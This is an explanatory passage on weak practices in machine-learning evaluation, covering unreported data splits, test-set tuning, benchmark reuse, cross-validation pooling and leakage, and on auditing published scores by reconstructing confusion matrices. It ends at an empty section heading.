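Some papers don't describe how they split the data. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed methods for making classifiers treat groups of people more equally. Of the 324 surveyed papers with experiments, 92 (28%) gave no information on the split, and only 143 reported how many times they had repeated the experiment with different splits.

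Hort and colleagues suggest that some papers may not report their data split because they used the default. The most popular data set, a census extract that 77% of the papers used, comes already divided into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and authors may have thought this too obvious to mention. Readers still can't tell whether a paper that doesn't report its split used the default.

Most of the papers divided their data into two parts, and only 36 also used a validation set. The others didn't necessarily tune on their test sets, because some may not have tuned anything, and the survey didn't count splits that researchers made beforehand to tune the underlying classifier.

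Other surveys found fewer omissions. Card and colleagues checked 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, and found that 92% described their splits. Only 24% reported validation accuracy and 10% reported how many settings they had tried, both of which readers need to judge the selection effect. Rahmani, Berkvens and Weyn (2025), in *Seismocardiography for Emotion Recognition*, reviewed 18 studies that used one data set to recognize emotions from pulse or breathing, and two gave no information on the split.

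*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count of how papers split their data. It covers 517 papers, published up to 2024, on systems that suggest products or films. Researchers usually test these systems by hiding some of each user's past choices. Many papers used several data sets, so the team counted 1,497 pairs of a paper and a data set. In 3.7% of the pairs, the split was undeclared or described too vaguely to classify. Another 8.4% used a fixed split from the data set's publisher or from earlier work, and possibly nobody now knows how it was made.

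This is much better than the 28% in the bias-mitigation survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Mancino and colleagues found their papers through well-cited surveys, and about three quarters appeared in leading journals or conferences. They also recorded only the general type of split, while Hort and colleagues looked for the split sizes.

Knowing the type of split is often not enough to tell what a result measures. Mancino and colleagues found that "leave-one-out", for instance, can mean hiding either a random choice from each user's history or the latest one. Hiding a random choice tests how well the system fills a gap in the past, with the user's later choices available as clues, while hiding the latest tests how well it predicts what the user will do next.

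A paper can give the exact proportions of its split without making clear how each part was used. Kolonin and Arinicheva compared their phrase lists with two earlier classifiers, whose papers both described an 80/20 split. One paper didn't mention a validation set. The other mentioned validation and test data but didn't say whether the validation cases came from the 80% or whether the 20% served as both. Neither paper came with code that could show how the data were used. A survey that checked only whether papers described their split would have counted both as complete.

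The ambiguity affects which method scores best. Kolonin and Arinicheva tried up to 4,050 combinations of settings for each of two versions of their method. The table shows macro F1 when they chose the settings and reported the result on the same cases, and when they used separate cases for each.

| Version | Same cases for both | Separate test set | Best earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted phrases | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
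| Unweighted phrases | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The unweighted version easily beats the earlier classifier in the first column and falls just short of it in the second. The weighted version beats it in both. Which column gives the fair comparison depends on how the earlier team got the results behind the 0.32, and nobody outside that team can tell. The 0.32 is itself a reconstruction, because the earlier paper reported an average F1 of 0.45, which didn't match its own results for each class. Some of the drop between the columns may be chance, since the separate test set contains different texts.

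### Choosing models by their test scores

In some fields, using the test set to choose the model has been normal practice. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reviewed research on metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together so that a computer can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird. Most papers had a training set and a test set but no validation set. They measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. Each measurement added another candidate to the search, on top of all the settings tuned on the same test set.

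Papers in the field had claimed large advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and colleagues retested a range of methods with the same network and training conditions, and tuned each by cross-validation on the training data. Most then performed about equally well, and the improvement over the years was "marginal at best".

The earlier comparisons were unfair in other ways besides tuning on the test set. Some authors used a stronger network for the new method than for its rivals. On one set of bird photographs, two commonly used networks differed by ten percentage points (41.1% against 51.1%) before any metric learning. The retest removed all of these advantages together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

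Researchers have continued to choose models using the same data on which they report results. Five of the 18 emotion-recognition studies that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed used a single split with no separate validation set, so any tuning was probably done on the test set. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing activities such as walking from wearable sensors, notes that researchers in that field commonly decide which parts of a model to keep by the same average score that they later report. Fregonara and colleagues found examples in some of the most widely copied machine-learning code. The official example for training image classifiers in PyTorch, a popular software library, scores the model on the validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. For many benchmarks, researchers also use that set to get their published result.

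### How much reuse distorts accuracy and rankings

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether scores on a public test set lose their meaning when thousands of researchers tune their models on it. They studied two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). They built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on it.

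Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. But the classifiers ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new images as on the old ones.

Years of reuse does not seem to have caused the drop, because each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old images, part of each gain would have disappeared on the new set. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the originals. Even a properly obtained test result can therefore be more than ten points higher than the result on new images collected in nearly the same way.

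The selection calculation also suggests that reuse would do little damage on ImageNet, whose public validation set, which researchers treat as a test set, has 50,000 images. For models with a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors, the best of 1,000 would be expected to score about 0.6 percentage points above its true accuracy. With 200 cases, the same search would add about nine points. The ImageNet results are therefore weak evidence that reuse is safe for medical data sets with a few hundred patients. *HARENA* makes a similar point about activity recognition, where data sets are smaller and differ in their sensors, and its authors know of nobody who has measured this kind of overfitting there.

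Fregonara and colleagues have since measured the effect directly. They tested eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, two of images or simple signals and three of language. For each design on each benchmark, they drew 30 new splits of the data and trained 30 models with random settings on each split, for a total of 36,000 models. From each group of 30, they picked the model with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. The second can never score lower than the first, so the gap measures how much test accuracy a researcher gains by using the test set to choose a model.

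The gain was statistically significant on all five benchmarks but mostly small compared with other sources of variation, such as which cases fell in which split. The two rules often picked the same model. On four of the benchmarks, the advantage appeared with just three random settings, but on CIFAR-10, which had by far the most data, it took about 15. This fits the calculation, in which chance matters less with larger sets of cases.

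When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every design on the test set, the ranking of the designs barely changed. When only some competitors tune on the test set, the comparison is unfair because only their results are inflated. The researchers don't recommend the practice, but they want authors who do it to disclose it so that others can compare results obtained in the same way.

Their experiment covers a mild form of test-set tuning, with 30 settings drawn at random. Researchers who use the test results to adjust their next attempt can search far more efficiently than a random draw does. Fregonara and colleagues cite an experiment by Koleiev and colleagues (2026) in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

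Leaderboards that show more detail may be easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) compares two kinds of leaderboard for multi-task benchmarks. One shows only new records in the overall score. The other also shows the score on each task for any entry that no earlier entry beats on every task. The paper proves limits on how many times people can reuse a test set of a given size before its scores become unreliable, and describes simple attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks.

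These results weaken a common explanation that benchmarks like ImageNet have held up so well because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best and so learn little about the test cases. The attacks were deliberate, so they don't show that ordinary researchers distort rankings this way. But the paper points out that a high rank for a language model is now worth a lot of money, which gives developers a reason to try.

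## Cross-validation, pooled results and leakage between splits

A result reported as "10-fold cross-validation, F1 0.83" is ambiguous. Ten folds produce ten confusion matrices, which researchers can turn into one F1 score in at least three ways. The reader also cannot tell whether the researchers counted recordings or patients, or whether they tuned the classifier inside or outside the folds. Even if the paper explains all this, information from the test cases may have leaked into the training data and inflated the score.

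### Averaging the folds or pooling the counts

Suppose a classifier finds 5 of the 10 positive cases in one fold and the only positive case in another, with no false positives in either. The folds have F1 scores of 0.667 and 1. The table shows three ways to combine the folds' results, along with a real example from Forman and Scholz's *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010) and the bias they found in simulations.

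| Method | Two folds above | Real example, four folds | Bias in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the F1 scores | 0.833 | 0.69 | Too low |
| Average precision and recall, then compute F1 | 0.857 | 0.73 | Too low when positives are very rare, otherwise slightly too high |
| Pool the counts, then compute F1 | 0.706 | 0.58 | Almost none |

Pooling the two folds gives TP = 6, FP = 0 and FN = 5, so F1 is 12 / 17 = 0.706. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gives a higher value because the single positive case in the second fold counts as much as the ten in the first. Accuracy doesn't have this problem when the folds are the same size, because pooling and averaging then give the same result.

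Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that in most, the authors didn't explain how they had combined results across folds. To compare ways of combining them, they simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times, using a classifier whose true F1 they had set in advance. Averaging F1 across folds underestimates it because losing a true positive lowers the score more than gaining one raises it. In a fold with four positives and no false positives, finding three gives an F1 of 0.857. Finding two would lower it by 0.19, while finding all four would raise it by 0.14.

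The differences are larger when the classifier predicts no positives in a fold. In another of their examples, the classifier found 10 of 16 positives with no false alarms, but predicted no positives in one of the four folds. Pooling gives an F1 of 0.77, while averaging gives 0.67 if that fold scores 0 and 0.89 if the software skips it.

For AUC, Forman and Scholz recommend averaging across folds instead, because each fold has its own classifier and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. In one example, the four folds had AUCs of 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87, an average of 0.92, but ranking all the cases together gave 0.80. In the version they examined, WEKA, a widely used toolkit, pooled both F1 and AUC in one interface and averaged both in another, so neither gave the recommended combination by default.

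Authors can remove the ambiguity about F1 by printing the confusion matrix for every fold. Ten folds need only 40 numbers, and readers can compute all three versions of F1 from them. Authors need to report AUC separately for each fold because readers can't compute it from these counts.

### The spread across folds

Results for each fold also show how much the score varies. An F1 of 0.83 is more convincing if the folds range from 0.80 to 0.86 than if they range from 0.50 to 1. But any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their cases, so a confidence interval that treats the ten scores as independent can be too narrow.

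Researchers can make the average more precise by repeating the split at random. Over K random splits, its variance is

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches τ, because every split reuses the same limited set of cases.

An older approximation for τ implied that, with 20% of the data held out, using more than about five splits would add little. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found larger gains. On real data, using 20 splits reduced the noise from the choice of test cases as much as making a single test set up to about 11 times larger.

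Cross-validation may be less common than people assume. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of reviews published between 2010 and 2023. The reviews covered 10,963 health studies, fewer than 14% of which were reported to use cross-validation. Some reviews may have omitted cross-validation that the studies did use.

### Tuning inside the folds

If researchers try 20 settings with five-fold cross-validation and report the best score, that score has the selection bias described earlier. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the tuning inside each outer fold. With 500 patients and five outer folds, the researchers set aside 100 patients and run a separate five-fold cross-validation on the other 400 to choose among the 20 settings. They retrain the model with the best setting on all 400, test it on the 100 they set aside, and repeat the process for the other four outer folds.

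This takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 training runs, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation. Tuning may also select different settings in each of the five outer folds, so the result describes the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than any one setting. Eve and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole procedures when they want to know which learning method is better, provided that the tuning uses only training data.

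The same rule applies to choosing features, the measurements that a classifier uses. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes software that selects features separately inside each outer fold and reports how much the selections overlap. If the overlap is small, the list of "important" features probably depends heavily on which cases were in the training set.

Many papers use simpler designs than cross-validation. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) reviewed 56 conference papers from 2019 to 2022. About a third used a single split into training and test data, another third added a validation set, and most of the rest used cross-validation. Researchers who used a single split may have tuned on the test set.

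An adequate description can be short: "We pooled the counts from ten folds to compute F1. Fold scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. We chose all settings by five-fold cross-validation within each training set."

### Recordings or patients

Suppose that a classifier labels short heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Two patients have 400 recordings each, and it gets 95% of them right. Eight others have 25 recordings each, and it gets 60% right. There are three reasonable ways to compute its accuracy:

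| What counts as one case | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | (760 + 120) / 1,000 | 0.88 |
| A patient, scored by the share of recordings that are right | (2 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.60) / 10 | 0.67 |
| A patient, labelled by the majority of recordings | 10 / 10 | 1.00 |

The last row assumes that all of a patient's recordings have the same true label. Even the eight harder patients each have 15 of 25 recordings classified correctly, so the majority label is correct for every patient.

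The first figure mostly describes the two patients who supplied 80% of the recordings. For a new patient, 0.67 is a better estimate of how often the classifier will label a recording correctly. If a doctor needs only one label per patient and can collect 25 recordings, the last figure is the relevant one. However, ten patients are too few to trust a perfect score.

The choice also affects the confidence interval. Treating the 1,000 recordings as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.86 to 0.90. An ordinary interval for the mean of the ten patients' accuracies is about 0.56 to 0.78, though this is rough with so few patients.

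Pooling the folds can be the wrong choice here. If each patient forms one fold, pooling the counts gives 0.88 and averaging the folds gives 0.67. Forman and Scholz's advice to pool assumes that cases are independent draws from one population, but several recordings of the same heart are not independent.

### How a "test" result can be wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage:

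| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the classifier on its training cases |
| Preprocessing before the split | They fill in missing values using the whole data set |
| Feature selection before the split | They pick the genes that best separate all patients, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray is in both sets |
| Features that wouldn't be available in use | Blood-pressure drugs help to predict high blood pressure |
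| Test cases older than training cases | A model trained on 2020 data "predicts" 2019 |
| Related cases on both sides | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism |

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than usual. They include leaving out borderline cases, even though this doesn't pass information from the test cases to the classifier. It makes the test too easy, so the scores are too high for the population the researchers want to describe.

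Leakage from feature selection can greatly inflate a classifier's score. If coin tosses determine the labels of 50 patients and the values of 5,000 yes-or-no features, the best feature will match about 75% of the labels by chance. If researchers pick that feature using all 50 patients and only then divide them into folds, a classifier that follows it will score about 0.75 in cross-validation, but its accuracy on new patients would be 0.50. If they picked the feature separately within each training set, the expected cross-validation score would also be 0.50.

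Other preprocessing may do less harm. Rescaling a measurement by its average over all cases doesn't use the labels, and in a large data set, leaving out the test cases would barely change the average. Still, computing the average from the training set alone is easy and removes any doubt about whether the test cases affected the results.

Duplicates across the training and test sets raise the test score of a classifier that memorizes, because it has already seen some of the test cases. If a fifth of the test cases also appear in the training set, a classifier that correctly classifies 70% of new cases can score 76%. Duplicates often occur when researchers combine public collections that share some of their sources. The appendix to *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for research based on machine learning, calls these combined collections "Frankenstein" data sets and gives an example from chest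 scans of Covid-19 patients.

Different recordings of one person can have a similar effect. If a random split puts half of each patient's recordings in the training set, the classifier can learn to recognize the patients and recall their diagnoses. Keeping all of a patient's recordings on the same side of the split prevents this. A mixed split can still be right for a device that will learn from its owner's earlier recordings, because the device will then be used on the same person.

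### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

Oversampling adds cases of the rarer class to the training data so that the classifier doesn't perform poorly on it. A common method, SMOTE, makes artificial cases by blending a real one with others that resemble it. If researchers oversample this way before splitting the data, some artificial training cases will be blends of real test cases, and the test set will contain artificial cases too.

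Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, demonstrated the problem with 10,000 cases made of random numbers. They labelled a random 10% of the cases positive, so there was nothing for a classifier to learn. The AUC on the test set was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, and 0.48 when they applied it after the split to the training set only.

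They then found 24 machine-learning studies that used a public data set of 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, each from a different pregnancy. Only 38 of the pregnancies ended in preterm birth. Many of the studies reported near-perfect results. Eleven of the 24 appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data, and the team reimplemented all eleven.

| Seven studies that reported AUC | Lowest | Highest |
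|---|---|---|
| Published result | 0.888 | 0.994 |
| Reimplemented, oversampling before the split | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| Reimplemented, oversampling after the split | 0.470 | 0.624 |

The other four studies reported accuracy, and the team came close to those results too by oversampling before the split. When they oversampled correctly, the best AUC they achieved for any of the eleven studies was 0.653, even after trying and tuning 19 oversampling methods.

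The reimplementations aren't exact copies, because some papers left out details. But the team filled these gaps in the way most favourable to the original results, and still got near-perfect scores only when they made the mistake. This is strong evidence that the original researchers had made it too. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes another way to look for this error, using consistency tests that check whether any confusion matrix could produce all the scores in a paper.

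Of the other 13 studies, eight tested on only part of the data without explaining why, and two cut recordings into segments, which risks putting pieces of one recording in both the training and test sets. Vandewiele and colleagues judged the remaining three sound. *REFORMS* states in its appendix that 21 of the 24 studies have leakage, but this is true only under the broad definition, which includes the eight studies that tested on only part of the data.

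### How many papers are affected

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. The latest table in their running survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, lists 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

These figures can't show what share of all machine-learning research has leakage, because the survey includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. The results also vary widely. One review of research on predicting court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and those 156 make up almost a quarter of the survey's 648 affected papers. A neuroimaging review found problems in 18 of 122. The true number of affected papers is probably well above 648, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

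Code can reveal leakage that a paper doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in all four that compared complex machine-learning models with logistic regression and claimed the complex models were better. Three used data in which missing values had been filled in for the training and test cases together, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better. They say nobody could have found any of these errors by reading the papers.

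Papers in leading journals can have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan's post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before other researchers discovered leakage in it.

### Fixed or random splits

Many benchmarks come with a fixed split that everyone uses. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) defend this practice for their data sets in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. If someone reimplements a method and gets a slightly lower score on different random folds, the cause could be chance or a bug. With a fixed split and a deterministic method, any difference means something is wrong. They also welcome cross-validation as an additional test.

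The drawback is that a ranking may hold only for that split. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) chose nine programs that label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Three failed to compile or run. The other six ranked in the published order on the usual split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and every difference was statistically significant.

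They then trained and tested the six programs on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over a program called LAPOS did not. The Stanford tagger had won by 97.35% to 97.22% on the usual split, but it was significantly better on only one of the random splits, and worse on two. On a version of the articles that another annotator had relabelled, it was worse on 14 of 20.

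Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger was overfitted to the usual split. The first set of random splits is weak evidence for this, because a small but real advantage could fail to reach significance, especially under the stricter threshold they used to allow for the 20 tests. The relabelled articles are better evidence that the advantage doesn't carry over. In a follow-up, Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed using cross-validation on several data sets to estimate the probability that one program is better than another, or that the two are practically equivalent.

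Accuracy was slightly higher on random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick suggest that this is because these splits put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets. On the usual split, for example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set.

In a reply, *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues took seven language tasks and tested models on new samples of text, such as news from another agency or headlines from a later year. Random splits had overestimated performance on all seven tasks, and could also rank models in the wrong order. For example, removing one component from a word-labelling program made it worse on random splits but better on the new sample. Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets or, failing that, splits that deliberately make the test cases different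 from the training cases.

Liu and Dorr (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, which compared four models that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. Scores from random splits were close to those on new test words, while deliberately difficult splits gave scores that were much too low. Model rankings from random splits also held more consistently on the new words.

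The two results are compatible because Liu and Dorr took their new words from the same lists as the training words. They had wanted data from other domains but couldn't find any for these languages. Random splits give a good estimate of performance on more data of the same kind, but Søgaard and colleagues were asking about performance on data from another source or time.

Benchmark organizers can use several splits and still allow exact comparison by publishing, say, 20 random splits as lists of case numbers, so that everyone trains and tests on the same 20. The number of splits needed depends on the claim. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that work with tables of data, uses up to 60 splits per data set. One split of each data set was enough to reproduce the overall ranking across all of them, but reliable rankings on individual data sets could require more.

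## Checking published scores by reconstructing the confusion matrix

Readers without a paper's code or data can still check whether its scores are possible, because all the scores from one confusion matrix are calculated from the same four counts. If no matrix could produce the published scores on the test set described in the paper, either the scores or the description must be wrong.

### Three scores imply a prevalence

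As noted earlier, accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positive and negative cases, so it must lie between them. For the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, accuracy is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.89. An accuracy of 0.95 with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.94 is impossible on any single test set.

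Rearranging the identity gives the prevalence:

prevalence = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity)

In the example, this is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10. If the paper reported that half of the patients had the disease, a reader would know something was wrong, even without seeing the matrix.

When the published scores are rounded, the formula gives only a range for the prevalence. If accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are reported as 0.89, 0.80 and 0.90, the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 0.20. If the same scores are reported to four decimals, the range shrinks to between 0.099 and 0.101. The closer sensitivity and specificity are to each other, the wider the range, and if they are equal, the formula gives 0 / 0.

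Other sets of three scores also work. With precision, recall and accuracy, for instance,

prevalence = precision × (1 − accuracy) / (precision + recall − 2 × precision × recall)

### Searching for every matrix that fits

A stricter check relies on the counts being whole numbers. With 100 positive and 900 negative cases, TP can be any whole number from 0 to 100 and TN any whole number from 0 to 900, which makes 91,001 possible pairs. A program can compute the scores for every pair and keep those that match all the printed scores after rounding. If none match, the scores are inconsistent with the described test set.

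The next table shows how many pairs match an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The last column gives the number of matches when the search uses the wrong class sizes for the test set.

| Scores printed to | 100 positives, 900 negatives | 150 positives, 850 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Two decimals | 9 | 5 |
| Three decimals | 1 | 0 |
| Four decimals | 1 | 0 |

From scores rounded to two decimals, the reader can work out that TP is 80, but can only narrow TN to between 806 and 814 and can't rule out a test set with 150 positives. With a third decimal, the reader can identify the matrix and rule out the wrong class sizes.

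Trying every pair of TP and TN is slow for large test sets, so *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, by Attila Fazekas and György Kovács, describes a shortcut. For each possible TP, the program works out the range of TN that each score allows and looks for a whole number that lies in all the ranges. Suppose there are 40 positives and 70 negatives, and accuracy is 0.927. If TP were 30, TN would have to be 72, but there are only 70 negatives, so TP can't be 30. The program only has to try each possible number of correct predictions in the smaller class, which makes the search practical even with millions of cases.

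Sometimes one score is enough to reveal an error, because the counts behind it must be whole numbers. Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, give an example with 100 positives, 1,000 negatives, an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.8100 and an F1 of 0.4894. These scores fit 81 true positives and 850 true negatives. If the accuracy were misprinted as 0.8474, it would imply 932.14 correct classifications. If there were really 110 positives, a sensitivity of 0.8100 would imply 89.1 true positives. Psychologists check averages in much the same way. For example, a report that 17% of ten participants did something must be wrong, because that would be 1.7 people.

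### From DConfusion to mlscorecheck

The method began in software defect prediction, where teams reported different metrics, so nobody could compare their classifiers. In *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012) derived formulas for recovering the confusion matrix from common combinations of metrics and applied them to 601 classifiers from 42 studies.

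The purpose of reconstructing the confusion matrices was to put the results on a common scale, but doing so also revealed errors. One set of results could not be right, and the team that reported it confirmed by email that they had printed false alarms in place of false positives. Two other teams confirmed that they had used non-standard definitions, one of precision and the other of sensitivity and specificity.

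The most serious case was a much-cited study by Elish and Elish (2008), which reported an F1 of up to 0.96. For one data set, it gave an accuracy of 0.9310, a precision of 0.9353 and a recall of 0.9947. These scores imply that 93.1% of the software components were positive, but only 6.9% had defects. The scores would fit if Elish and Elish had treated the healthy components as the positive class. With defective components as the positive class, recall would be about 0.07 and F1 about 0.12. Elish and Elish didn't reply to several emails, but other researchers who used the same settings had obtained results close to the recalculated ones.

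These formulas treat rounded scores as exact, so they can produce impossible values. For another data set in that study, TN came out as −0.0002 of all cases. Bowes and colleagues recognized this as a rounding problem, but another user might mistake the negative number for an error in the paper. They later developed the method further in a journal article, *DConfusion* (2014). The audit below used a tool named after that article.

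Kovács had separately developed a similar method to work out which pixels other researchers had counted in images of the retina. He and Fazekas turned it into a general test that treats each printed score as a range and handles 20 different scores. They released it in 2023 as mlscorecheck, a free Python package with 17 test functions: ten for two-class problems, six for problems with more classes, and one for predictions of numbers. The package also includes the class sizes of ten public medical data sets.

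### Scores averaged over folds

Averaging scores over cross-validation folds can break the identity. Suppose one fold has 99 positives and 1 negative, another has 1 positive and 99 negatives, and the classifier misclassifies only the lone negative in the first and the lone positive in the second. Average sensitivity and average specificity are both 0.50, but average accuracy is 0.99. Real folds are rarely so uneven. The identity holds for the averages if every fold has the same prevalence, but is otherwise only approximate.

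An exact test has to find a TP and a TN for every fold, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five folds of about ten positives and ten negatives each give around ten billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács instead use integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. One condition might be that the average of TP divided by the number of positives, over all folds, rounds to the printed sensitivity. If the solver proves that no whole numbers satisfy all the conditions, the scores are inconsistent with the described folds.

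They illustrate this with five folds that each have 100 or 101 positives and 200 or 201 negatives. The solver finds a solution for the true averages (accuracy 0.8290, sensitivity 0.7391 and specificity 0.8741), but finds none if accuracy is changed to 0.8280.

The technique works only for scores that are linear in TP and TN when the class sizes are fixed. For averaged results, mlscorecheck therefore supports only accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, and can't test F1, precision or MCC. Authors can make inconsistencies easier to detect by also reporting the lowest and highest fold scores, which limit the possible score for each fold.

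The solver also needs the number of positives in each fold, which few papers report. If the researchers stratified the folds, spreading each class across them as evenly as possible, a reader can work out these numbers from the class sizes. If they didn't say whether they stratified, the solver can try every possible division, of which there are 673 for 30 positives and 300 negatives in five folds.

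Testing averaged scores as if they were pooled can make correct scores look wrong. In the example above, the average F1 is 0.7443. Someone who assumed the scores were pooled would find that only TP = 371 and TN = 875 give values close to the printed accuracy and sensitivity. Those counts give an F1 of 0.7427, so they would wrongly conclude that the paper contained an error. The mlscorecheck package has separate functions for averaged and pooled scores to make users think about which they have. If the paper doesn't say, Fazekas and Kovács recommend running both tests and calling the scores inconsistent only if both fail.

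### An audit of defect-prediction papers

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues used DConfusion for the broadest audit of this kind, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019). It covered 2,456 results from 49 papers on defect prediction published between 2000 and early 2018. They tried to reconstruct the confusion matrix behind each result, then looked for contradictions, such as an MCC outside its possible range or a prevalence that didn't match the data set.

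| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% |
| Checked, no problem found | 1,479 | 60.2% |
| Could not be checked | 715 | 29.1% |

The paper's text gives the number of results with too little information to check as 823, but the table gives it as 715. The table's figures add up to 2,456, so 823 can't be right if the other two rows are. Shepperd and colleagues may have counted 108 results as inconsistent because they contained an obvious error, even though they lacked the scores needed for a full reconstruction. About 15% or 16% of the results that could be checked were inconsistent, depending on which figure is used.

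The inconsistent results came from 16 of the 49 papers. Seven papers had a statistical error, which was running many significance tests without adjusting for the number of tests. This makes false discoveries more likely. One paper had both kinds of error, so 22 papers (45%) had at least one. The paper reporting these counts also gives the total as 22 out of 35, leaving out 14 papers whose matrices couldn't be checked. But its own table lists three of the 22 among those 14, so the correct figure is 19 out of 35.

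These figures could be too high or too low. DConfusion ignores averaging over folds, so it can give false alarms, as Fazekas and Kovács point out. But Shepperd and colleagues would have missed many small errors, because they accepted a recalculated prevalence within 0.1 of the reported one and recalculated scores within 0.05 of the originals. They also did not establish how many of the errors they found affected a paper's conclusions.

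The 49 papers were a convenience sample, collected for a review of classifiers that learn without labels, so the error rate may not apply to other fields or even to defect prediction as a whole. Outsiders still often have no better way to check published scores than reconstructing the confusion matrix, because few of the newer defect-prediction papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited linked to their code.

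### Two pixel regions in retinal images

Doctors look at the blood vessels in the retina for signs of disease, and researchers have published hundreds of programs that mark these vessels in photographs. Each pixel counts as one case, and vessel pixels are the positives. Most researchers use DRIVE, a public data set with 20 training and 20 test images, so their results ought to be comparable.

But the retina fills only a disc in the middle of each rectangular image. About 30% of the pixels lie outside this disc, and any program can tell that they aren't vessels. Some researchers count only the pixels inside the disc, while others count them all, and most don't say which. If a program gets every outside pixel right,

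accuracy on all pixels ≈ 0.70 × accuracy inside the disc + 0.30

An accuracy of 0.95 inside the disc therefore becomes about 0.965 on the whole image.

Counting the whole retinal image instead of only the field of view adds many negatives but no vessel pixels, so the prevalence calculated from the scores is lower. In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021), Kovács and Fazekas used this difference to work out which region researchers had counted in 100 papers. About 30% of the scores fitted neither region. Each of the rest fitted only one, and the papers' rankings mixed scores from both regions.

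The difference is large enough to change whether a program appears to beat a human. DRIVE includes a second human annotator's markings, which researchers use as a benchmark for their programs. That person's accuracy is 0.9473 inside the disc and 0.9636 on all pixels. After Kovács and Fazekas converted the published results to accuracy inside the disc, the best program scored 0.9582. It was about one percentage point better than the human there, but would look worse if someone compared its score with the human's score on all pixels.

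Authors can avoid the confusion by reporting accuracy for both regions and labelling each figure. *MDFI-Net* (2024) does this, reporting 0.9652 inside the disc and 0.9791 on the whole image. Sensitivity is almost the same in both regions (0.8369 and 0.8366), and F1 is 0.8379 in both, because neither metric uses true negatives.

### An oversampled test set

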